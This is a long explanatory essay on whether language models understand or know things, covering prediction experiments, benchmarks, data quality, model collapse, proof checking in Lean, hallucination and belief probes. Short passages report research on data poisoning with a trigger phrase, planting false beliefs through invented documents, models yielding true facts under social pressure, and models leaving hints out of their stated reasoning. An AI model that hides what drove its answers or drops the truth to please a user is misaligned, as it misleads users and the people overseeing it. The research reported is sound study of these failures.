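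Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the kind used in language models on the orbits of millions of simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting where the planets would go. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best fitted its outputs. If it had learned Newton's law, the force should have grown with the two masses and shrunk with the square of the distance. Instead, the formula was nonsensical, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network seems to have learned many separate rules of thumb that gave good predictions.

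In another Othello experiment, a network trained to predict legal moves tended to treat two boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were different. It had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but not necessarily more.

The network in the experiment on planets was not a chatbot and had never read about gravity. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) some examples of forces and asked them to predict others. These models did not recover Newton's law either, although all three can state it and solve textbook problems with it. The experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a system has found the explanation behind what it predicts, but not that a language model cannot understand mechanics. The finding matters for language models because they are first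 trained to predict the next word.

### What do high scores rule out?

By autumn 2026, the best models had passed some very hard tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, from the research institute Epoch AI. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and had then solved the last remaining problem that no AI had yet solved.

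ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small games without instructions, in which the player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score in March 2026 was 0.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% that September.

These results rule out the simplest kind of parrot, a machine that finds a stored text and repeats it. There is no stored text on how to win an unfamiliar game. The mathematics results are slightly weaker evidence, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, but a model could not have copied a solution from the internet if the solution was never there.

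However, *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) finds that models often score higher on a particular test without improving at the general ability it was meant to measure. When researchers introduce a harder test of the same ability, scores often fall. This may be because the new test is more difficult or because questions from the old one leaked into the training data, and it is usually hard to tell which.

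A score may also be due to more than the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model works with. Anyone who takes the higher score as a sign of understanding should probably credit that understanding to the whole system, as defenders of the systems reply do with the Chinese room.

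A score also doesn't show how a system got its answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, but nobody would have guessed its method from the answer. The potemkin results also suggest that an exam that works for people may not work for a machine that makes different mistakes. Still, success at hundreds of new steps in an unfamiliar game is much harder to explain away than a correct definition of a haiku.

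### In which senses do language models understand?

If understanding a sentence means being able to draw the right conclusions from it and apply it to new cases, then language models understand a great many sentences. Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, and Qwen3 sometimes followed 15 or more new rules at once. Alex understood "color" by the same standard, and models meet it for far more words than he did, though not for every word they use.

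No single verdict fits a language model, just as none fits the parrot Alex, who used some words and only recited others. GPT-4o could follow an instruction to write in a language of rare letter pairs, but it could not always write the rhyme it had just explained. It was parroting, in the ordinary sense of the verb, with the rhyme scheme but not with the invented language. One can tell the difference by asking for something that cannot be produced by reciting, as a teacher does to find out whether a pupil has understood.

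A stricter standard requires understanding to be consistent, so that someone who can explain a concept can also recognise an example of it and say what would change if it did not apply. The models of 2024 and early 2025 often failed to meet this standard. People sometimes fail too, but probably less often after explaining a concept so well. It would be worth repeating the potemkin tests on the newest models, this time with people taking them too.

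Some philosophers say that understanding a word requires a connection between the word and the thing it stands for, or a conscious experience of grasping what is meant. The experiments do not settle whether models meet either requirement. A feature for Texas that leads to "Austin" represents Texas only if something connects the feature to the place, and philosophers have long disputed what could make that connection, which they call grounding. Researchers have not found a feeling of understanding inside a model, but they would not know what to look for.

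## What does "garbage in, garbage out" show about machine knowledge?

The programmers' maxim "garbage in, garbage out" means that a program's results can be no better than its data. Language models learn largely from the internet, which contains a lot of nonsense, so the maxim seems to be a reason to deny that they know anything. Unlike the parrot comparison and the Chinese room, this argument would apply even to a machine that understood every word it read.

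### From Babbage to Rand

The idea is older than the phrase. The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed two mechanical calculators, the Difference Engine and the Analytical Engine, but finished neither. In his 1864 memoirs, he recalled that two members of Parliament had asked him whether a machine given wrong figures would produce the right answers. He could not understand "the kind of confusion of ideas" that led to such a question.

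The question was better than Babbage thought. The blogger quuxplusone (2018) notes in *Pray-Mister-Babbage problems* that spell-checkers and error-correcting codes are serious attempts to get right answers from wrong input. The simplest such code sends every digit three times. If 7, 7, 7 arrives as 7, 2, 7, the receiver takes the majority and reads 7.

Babbage himself had planned a check of this kind. The Analytical Engine was to use logarithms punched on cards. If it needed the logarithm of 2303, it would ring a bell, and an attendant would bring the card. The engine would subtract the number printed on the card from 2303. If the result was not zero, it would ring a louder bell and stop until the attendant brought the right card. This would catch a wrong card, but not a wrong logarithm on the right card. To avoid wrong logarithms, Babbage relied on the engine to calculate and punch the cards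 itself.

In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Ada Lovelace wrote that the machine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what we know how to order it to do. Her point differs from "garbage in, garbage out" because it would apply even if all the data were perfect.

The earliest printed use of the phrase cited in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) is from an Indiana newspaper article of 10 November 1957 about the US Army's computers. William Mellin, an army programmer, explained that if a programmer makes mistakes, the machine will too, and it can't correct them because it can't think for itself. Mellin was referring to bad programming, but by 1961 another newspaper was applying the phrase to the quality of the information fed into a computer. That December, a reader of the Los Angeles Times complained that data-processing people used the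 phrase as an excuse, when a proper system should include controls that ensure the right results.

Ayn Rand applied the maxim to people. In her 1974 lecture "Philosophy: Who Needs It", excerpted in the Ayn Rand Lexicon under *Subconscious*, she compared the subconscious to a computer that the conscious mind programs and whose print-outs are emotions. She said people who never reach firm convictions leave the programming to chance, and then have feelings they can't explain. Rand was warning her audience to think, and didn't discuss there whether computers can know anything. Any argument from her that they can't would have to come from her theory of concepts, which requires a mind that perceives things.

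### Three claims in one maxim

Someone who quotes the maxim may mean that bad data gives bad results, that a machine adds nothing to its data, or that a machine cannot tell good data from bad. Mellin's explanation combines the first and third claims, and Lovelace's remark is a version of the second. One claim could be true of a machine while another is false. Babbage's engine, for example, would have originated nothing but would still have rejected a wrong card.

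Logic supports a weak version of the claim that bad data gives bad results. A valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, but it can still reach a true conclusion from false premises. For example, "Paris is in Italy" and "Italy is in Europe" together imply that Paris is in Europe, which is true. Someone who believed it only for this reason would be right by luck, and most philosophers would deny that he knew it.

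Language models repeat common errors, as the maxim would lead us to expect. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst, probably because they had learned the errors in their training text more thoroughly. These were early models such as GPT-3, and developers have since trained models to avoid many of these mistakes.

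The claim that a machine adds nothing has a theorem on its side. Suppose someone draws a card *X* from a shuffled pack. A clerk notes only its suit, *Y*, and a computer turns the clerk's note into a report, *Z*. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the average amount by which learning *Y* reduces our uncertainty about *X*. Identifying one card out of 52 takes log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits, and the suit supplies 2 of them. According to the data-processing inequality, if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

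*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

So the report cannot carry more than 2 bits of information about the card, however clever the program is. If the note says "hearts" and the program announces the queen of hearts, it will be right only once in 13 times. For the same reason, software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate can only fill in plausible digits where the blur has destroyed the real ones.

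The theorem gives Lovelace less support than it seems to. It limits how much information a result can carry about its source, not how much anyone can learn from the result. For example, 8,633 is the product of the primes 89 and 97. A program that finds these factors adds no information in the theorem's sense, because the number already determines them, but hardly anyone can tell what they are by looking at it. Turing replied to Lovelace in a similar way in 1950, saying that machines often surprised him and that it is a fallacy to assume that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

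Modern examples are more impressive than the factors of 8,633. Scientific American reports that the key step in a result by OpenAI's Astra combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The combination apparently was not in the data, although a follower of Lovelace could say that both ideas were. Human mathematicians also prove many theorems by combining other people's ideas.

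### Models that learn from models

The best case for the maxim comes from models that learn from the output of other models, which matters because so much text on the internet now comes from chatbots. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles and had it write new text. They trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. Each model wrote worse than the one before. The ninth model, given a passage about medieval church architecture to continue, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline "model collapse".

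Much of the damage comes from chance. Suppose a rare word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and a model that has learned this frequency writes 1,000 words. The probability that the rare word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, the next model trains on text without the word, and no later model can bring it back. Unusual words and facts therefore tend to disappear first. The data-processing inequality applies here because each model's information about the world comes only through the previous one.

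Later research suggests that collapse depends heavily on throwing away the original text. Even in the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, keeping a tenth of it in every generation made the decline much smaller. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared training each generation only on the previous one's output with training it on that output plus all the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, the first method makes the error after *n* generations *n* times the error of the first generation. With the second, the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times that of the first generation, which never exceeds about 1.64. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

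Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues were less optimistic. They found, also in 2024, that even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop improving the model. This is milder than the collapse in the jackrabbit example, because the model doesn't break down. In another study, several of the same researchers found that they could avoid the problem by using even an imperfect checker to select the better outputs for training. The effect of training on machine-written text therefore depends a good deal on who or what selects the text.

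### When errors cancel

Bad data can give good results if the errors in it are independent. Suppose you ask 101 people a yes-or-no question, and each of them has a 60% chance of being right, regardless of what the others say. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101,

which comes to about 98%. The French philosopher Condorcet published the principle in 1785. No single person here is much better than a coin, but someone who counts the votes will almost always get the right answer.

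The calculation fails if the people share their errors. If all 101 copied their answer from the same website, asking all of them is no better than asking one, and the majority is right 60% of the time. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. So on a popular misconception, such as the one about knuckles, a model that followed the majority would do worse than a typical person.

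A neural network can benefit from this cancelling without being programmed to count votes. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits. For every correct label in the training data, they added 100 labels picked at random. About 89% of the labels were wrong, but the networks still read more than 90% of new digits correctly. The random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, so for a picture of a 4, the label "4" turned up about 11 times in 101 and every other digit about 10 times, and that small difference was enough for the networks to learn from. If all the wrong labels had been "9", the networks would have learned to label every digit a 9.

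In 2024 Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues trained models to predict the next move in online chess games between people. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, roughly beginner level. When it chose among moves in proportion to the probabilities it had learned, it played about as well as these players. When it nearly always chose the most probable move, it played at a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone whose games it had learned from.

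According to the researchers, this happens because weak players blunder in different ways. In the same position, one player overlooks a threat to the queen and another gives away a rook, but the sensible move is still the most common. Always choosing it amounts to taking a vote on each move. A model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them, and the researchers suggest that this is because those games were less varied. So a model can be better than all of its sources, but only if they don't make the same mistakes.

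### Can a machine tell good data from bad?

A machine can take a vote without recognising which sources are reliable, but a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that language models can learn to recognise this too, at least to some extent. They trained a model on statements that an invented name stood for a famous person, along with questions and answers about that person. One random tag marked statements that agreed with the answers, and another marked statements that didn't. The researchers then gave the model new statements with the same tags, but without questions and answers to show which were true. The model made more use of the statements with the reliable tag.

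People also learn which newspapers to trust partly by noticing which ones turn out to be right. But a model can do this only if its data contains some sign of reliability and it has had a chance to learn what the sign means. Babbage's engine, for example, could reject a wrong card only because each card had its number printed on it.

A small number of bad documents can also corrupt a model's output. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models on text that included planted documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase. The number needed hardly depended on the model's size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This is an almost literal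 case of garbage in, garbage out, and the clean text did not prevent it because the phrase appeared only in the planted documents.

### Checking the answers

In all these cases, the machine has to rely on its training data. But the data-processing inequality applies only when the machine has no other source of facts. If the computer in the card example can look at the card, its report may contain all 5.7 bits.

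A machine that starts with garbage can still reach the truth if it can check its answers. A program that guesses the factors of 8,633 at random will be wrong nearly every time, but it can divide 8,633 by each guess, discard those that leave a remainder, and print only 89 and 97. Unit tests provide a similar check on code, though code that passes them may still fail in untested cases.

AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind described in 2017, took this idea much further. It started with the rules of chess but no human games, and at first it moved at random. By playing against itself and adjusting to wins and losses, it became stronger than the best chess program of the time within a day. Its first games were garbage, but the rules always determined the result.

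In mathematics, the check can be a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a proof. It works like this:

1. Someone, or a model, writes the theorem in Lean, with an exact definition of every term.
2. The model writes the proof in Lean as well.
3. A small program goes through the proof and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. If a proof went from *x* − 5 = 2 to *x* = −3, the program would reject it, because the sign is wrong.

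Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of how the model found it or how much nonsense the model had read. As Epoch AI points out, we can trust a proof that passes as long as the problem was written correctly in Lean.

Without such a check, only experts can tell whether a long proof is right. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI concluded from experts' comments that at least five of the proofs were probably correct, but one it had been confident about was wrong. That August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten older problems and released Lean proofs of all ten. Quartz (2026) reports that the proofs contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step left unproved.

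OpenAI's next large release was less thorough. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They belonged to 372 families of related results and came from a test in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had Lean versions of "many" of the proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, puts the share at about 42% of the main results. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

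OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, so a single mistake made all three wrong. A complete and faithful Lean proof would have exposed it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

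Mathematicians could not easily make up for the missing checks. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found only seven of interest, and only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

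A Lean proof also guarantees only what is written in Lean. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. Someone who correctly accepted the theorem after checking only the code could therefore still be wrong about the paper's proof.

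### False answers from true data

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues argue that accurate data alone would not prevent false output, because a language model can produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. People call these falsehoods hallucinations when they are plausible. The researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

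Birthdays are difficult because they follow no pattern. A model can work out a sum that it has never seen, but it can't work out the birthday of a stranger. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once.
2. Then about 20% of further statements of the same kind will concern people whose birthday never appeared at all. This comes from a method of estimation that Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed. If a fifth of the butterflies in your net belong to species you have caught only once, there is about a one in five chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species.
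3. A model that imitates the text will give dates for these people about as confidently as for anyone else, and will be right only about once in 365 times.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error rate. If *N* is the number of statements about birthdays and *s* is the share of them that concern people who appear once, then with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

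The 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text, and it should be small for a model trained only to predict text. With 100 million statements and *s* = 0.2, the limit is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is close to zero. Even if all 100 million statements are true, the model will still get nearly one birthday in five wrong.

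Not every machine has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could look up answers to a fixed list of questions and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent a birthday, and the limit would not apply to it because it would not be imitating the text. Developers can also train a model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, or let it search for one.

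Kalai and colleagues think that models keep guessing after this further training partly because of how people test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits ignorance. They propose telling the model that it will lose points for mistakes. If it loses nine points for a wrong answer, for example, guessing raises its expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. Cleaning the data would not replace this change in scoring.

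### Does bad data rule out understanding?

"Garbage in, garbage out" does not bear directly on whether a machine understands anything, because people can understand false claims they learned from bad sources. For about 1,400 years, European physicians learned from the works of Galen that the liver keeps making new blood from food and that the body uses it up. They understood this claim, in the sense that they could explain it and draw conclusions from it, but they did not know it, because it is false.

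Physicians could correct their errors the same way machines can, by checking what they had read against something outside the texts. William Harvey, who had studied the same tradition as everyone else, did this in 1628. He estimated how much blood the heart pumps and found that in half an hour it came to more than the whole body contains. The liver could not make that much from food, so the blood had to circulate. A language model that can only repeat what it has read about the heart is in the position of Galen's readers. One that can run tests or measure things is better off, though it may still be worse than Harvey at thinking of what to measure.

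Good data doesn't produce understanding either. A calculator gives the right sum almost every time and, by most standards, understands nothing. Similarly, a mathematician who learns that a proof has passed Lean's checks has an excellent reason to believe the theorem, even if she can't follow the proof. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand OpenAI's manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If that proof is correct, he could learn that the result is true long before he understands why.

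## Can a language model know that what it says is true?

Even if a mathematician can know that a theorem is true because its proof passed Lean's checks, it is less clear whether the model that wrote the proof also knows this. Propositional knowledge is usually said to require truth, belief and grounds. Many of the sentences a model writes are plainly true, so the dispute is about whether the model believes them and has grounds for them.

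Few people would say that an encyclopedia or a thermometer knows anything, though each has something that knowledge requires. The encyclopedia contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", and its editors had good reasons to print it. But the book has no beliefs, and the page would not change if France moved its capital. The thermometer does respond to the facts, but it does nothing with the reading, whereas someone who believes it is 30°C leaves her coat at home.

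### What would make a state a belief?

*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a quick argument for machine belief. Language models seem to know a lot about the world, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Knowledge is a special kind of belief, so models have beliefs. The argument is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that models know anything.

The paper then raises a harder problem, which is that even if some states inside a model represent the world, they may not be beliefs. People also represent things they only imagine or hope for, but a belief, unlike these, is correct only if it is true. Someone who believes that Paris is in Italy has made a mistake, while someone who daydreams that it is has not. In the first stage of a model's training, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the next word of the text. If the text is a fairy tale, the correct prediction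 may be that the wolf talks. A state inside the model could therefore represent what a text is likely to say, whether or not it is true.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. He thought we could at least sensibly ask whether the whole dialogue system around the model has beliefs, but that the simple question-answering program he discussed had none, because it could not use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways we do. A system that searches the web, finds that its first answer was wrong and corrects it comes closer to meeting this standard, though he also thought such a program does not share our world.

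*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) rejects the argument about the bare model because that argument infers how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants rather than for being right, yet people keep track of the truth about many things. A model might likewise keep track of which statements are true because this helps it predict text. Researchers can test whether this happens.

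### Looking for beliefs inside a model

You can find out how strongly a person believes something by offering her bets. This doesn't work with a model, which cannot spend its winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a mark that separates true statements from false ones. They give four tests of whether such a mark is like a belief:

1. **Accuracy.** The mark should usually be right about things the model has had every chance to learn.
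2. **Coherence.** It should survive rewording and respect logic. A model may have no idea whether the number of stars is even, but its confidence that the number is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 100%.
3. **Uniformity.** The same mark should work for cities, numbers and every other subject.
4. **Use.** What the model writes should depend on the mark.

An early attempt failed the test of coherence. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, small separate networks that receive a model's internal activity, but not the sentence it is processing, and classify the sentence as true or false. The probes did well, but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and never "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%,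 about what guessing would achieve. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

Such coincidences are hard to avoid because researchers can test probes only on settled facts, and most settled facts are also easy to look up and accepted by most educated people. A probe that detected whether a statement agrees with an encyclopedia would get nearly the same score as one that detected whether it is true.

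Later probes are more accurate on negated statements. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found that one direction in a model's activity separates true statements from false ones, while another flips when a statement contains "not". Earlier probes had combined the two, and separating them gave an accuracy of about 94%. There is also some evidence that models use such directions, because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark could make models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing the models' activity along one.

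Researchers have also tried to give models new beliefs. In 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models on invented documents that treated a false claim as true. The models often applied the claim to related questions and kept asserting it when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were more fragile, and the researchers could use probes to distinguish them from what the model had learned from ordinary training. We would expect roughly this if the model had a body of connected beliefs and some claims fit it better than others.

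So some models have states that function in some of the ways beliefs do. A thermometer's reading meets the accuracy requirement, but it concerns only one subject and has no logical relations to anything else. Nothing in an encyclopedia uses one sentence to produce another.

### Rewording and pressure

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) finds strong evidence that language models represent the world, but argues that having beliefs and desires also requires robust dispositions to act. A system that affirmed a claim in one conversation and denied it in the next probably wouldn't believe the claim or its denial.

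Rewording a question sometimes changes a language model's answer. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose a ball on a box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. Anyone who believes the first answer and knows what the words mean should give the same answer about a sphere and a cube. But this was one question put to a model from 2023. Other researchers have found that models are fairly consistent under rewording and translation on simple factual topics, and less so on controversial ones.

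A harder test is whether a model stands by a fact under pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five basic facts, including that two plus two is four and that the Earth is round. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Some attempts appealed to friendship, such as telling the model that partners must share their beliefs. Others were philosophical, pointing out that the model has only its training data and cannot check anything for itself. None offered evidence about the fact in question.

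All the models eventually gave up a true claim under pressure. The October 2025 models usually did so within three to eight turns. One of them, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be "vulnerable". Several of the newer models recognized the appeals to friendship as a tactic but yielded to the philosophical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, and later stopped standing by the claim.

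This test is strict. Each conversation ran five times, and a model counted as giving way if it agreed with the falsehood or suspended judgement even once. Sokol and colleagues did not test people with the same script, and they admit that a model might be playing along without showing it.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares true opinions to statues that run away unless they are tied down, and says that reasoning ties them down and makes them knowledge. By this standard, the models had only a loose hold on "two plus two is four". But a student may well have known something in the morning even if a friend argued her out of it that afternoon. The results are better evidence that the models can be argued out of any belief than that they had no beliefs when the conversation began.

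### Is it enough to be reliable?

If a model does have beliefs, some of the true ones may still not be knowledge. Suppose you look at a clock that shows three o'clock, and it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly 12 hours ago. You have a true belief and a good reason for it, but most philosophers would say you don't know the time. A model could be right in the same way if its training text named someone as president who has since lost office and won it back.

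*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the main division among philosophers over what rules out this kind of luck. Internalists think a belief is justified by something available to the believer, such as her reasons. Externalists think it is enough that a reliable process produced the belief, even if she doesn't know the process is reliable.

The philosopher David Armstrong, an externalist, compared some of our knowledge to the readings of a good thermometer. The philosopher Keith Lehrer answered with a story about a Mr Truetemp. A surgeon secretly puts a device in his head that measures the temperature and makes him believe the result. His beliefs about the temperature are always right, but he has never checked them and cannot say why he holds them. Lehrer thought that Mr Truetemp does not know the temperature, while an externalist can say that he does.

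A language model is in some ways like Mr Truetemp, since it usually cannot say which documents taught it that Paris is the capital of France. Most people cannot say where they learned this either, but we usually think they still know it. If they do, knowing something doesn't require remembering one's original reasons for believing it.

Externalists have a different difficulty with models, because they must specify what has to be reliable. The same network gives the capitals of countries almost without error and invents strangers' birthdays. As a whole it is not very reliable, so it would know nothing. But if we judge it on each kind of question separately, it might know the capitals and not the birthdays. We judge people this second way, and accept that someone may be reliable about football and hopeless about medicine.

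Internalists care that a chatbot can give reasons whenever someone asks for them. But someone can have good reasons for a belief and still hold it for a different reason. A detective might suspect the butler only out of dislike, yet cite the fingerprints in his report. Chacón Sartori argues that an artificial knower would have to believe things because of its reasons, a link philosophers call the basing relation, and that its explanations would have to be coherent and fit the facts.

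Language models often give inaccurate or incomplete accounts of how they reached an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, explained an addition by a method it had not used. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. An internalist can reasonably say that a model has not justified its answer if it leaves out the source, while an externalist would ask whether the hints were reliable.

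Under one definition in *Defining Knowledge* (2024), a model knows something if it is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable. Researchers can then see how the model reached its answer without relying on the model's own explanations. This is a sensible requirement for a machine we have to rely on. As an account of knowledge it has an odd consequence, because a model could gain knowledge when somebody invented a better way to look inside it.

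### Instrumental knowledge and its critics

Yildirim and Paul suggest that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which a system has if it can answer a wide enough range of prompts in ways that are mostly true and relevant. People also have "worldly knowledge", which draws on an inner model of objects, places and other minds that matches the structure of the real ones. For example, you know that a box on a ball will fall off because you have a sense of how things move when pushed.

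Yildirim and Paul granted GPT-4 instrumental knowledge and asked how much worldly knowledge could come with it. A network is too small to memorise all its training text, so it has to compress it, and a good way to compress many descriptions of falling glasses may be to represent how things fall. Othello-GPT, which built a representation of the board from lists of moves, shows that this can happen. But games have few pieces and clear rules. In a study of colour, a model's arrangement of colour words correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with how people see colours. Yildirim and Paul expected models to acquire partial worldly knowledge, and said a rough grasp is enough for most tasks.

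In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), the philosophers and cognitive scientists Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied that this is entirely mistaken. They argue that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic, but that neither is ignorant. Both are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. In their view, a language model also performs our tasks and has no tasks of its own.

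Goddu and colleagues also object that prediction is not causal understanding. If you see lights on a wall repeating green, yellow, red, you can predict that green will follow red without knowing that a traffic light outside the window produces the pattern, or that closing the curtains would stop it. They think we learn about causes by acting and seeing what changes, and that watching cannot replace this.

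This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Many systems now both predict and act. They change a line of code, run it and see what happens, and the best ones can work out the controls of an unfamiliar game by trying them. Goddu and colleagues could answer that these systems still act only for us. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "agentic tool" for something between a tool and an agent, which pursues goals with some independence although people set its objectives.

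Being a tool probably doesn't rule out knowledge either. A guide dog serves its owner's purposes on a route its owner chose, and it still knows the way home. Before electronic computers, astronomers employed clerks to do sums all day for purposes that didn't interest the clerks, who still knew the answers. Goddu and colleagues would say that dogs and clerks are living agents with needs of their own. Their argument then depends on the claim that only living things can know. The examples of the map and the abacus do little to support that claim, since neither can respond to a new question.

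The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith also deny that models know anything, but for a different reason. They hold that human intelligence belongs to a complex living system, and that our mathematics cannot describe such systems well enough for anyone to build one. In their view, a language model only calculates likely sequences of symbols, and the things it describes are like characters in a novel, who have no properties beyond those the author wrote down. They may be right that nobody can engineer a copy of the human mind, but it would not follow that a machine needs one to know the capital of France.

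In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes like these to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The exchange about maps and abacuses fits this view, because each side could accept the other's account of what models do.

### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth even when it gets things right, because its makers designed it to produce convincing text. They take the term "bullshit" from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true. A liar does care, since he wants to lead people away from the truth. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination", which suggests that the program normally perceives the world and has briefly failed to.

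The accusation is a better fit for a model that only imitates text than for one whose developers reward it for correct sums and working code. Those rewards give the model something like a concern for truth in those areas.

Indifference to the truth also does not rule out knowing it. A politician who would say anything to win a vote may still know that unemployment has risen. The charge that chatbots are indifferent to the truth is therefore a reason not to take their word, but it does not settle what they know.

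### Can a model tell what it knows?

A good expert knows roughly how far to trust her own answers. One measure of this is calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, the first ten with 90% confidence and the second ten with 60%. If nine of the first ten and six of the second ten are right, the model is perfectly calibrated. If only seven and five are right, its confidence is too high by 20 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, an average error of 15 points.

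Perfect calibration can be useless, though. If the model had said "75%" about all 20 answers, it would also have been perfectly calibrated, because 15 of them are right. But nobody could have used its confidence to pick out the five mistakes.

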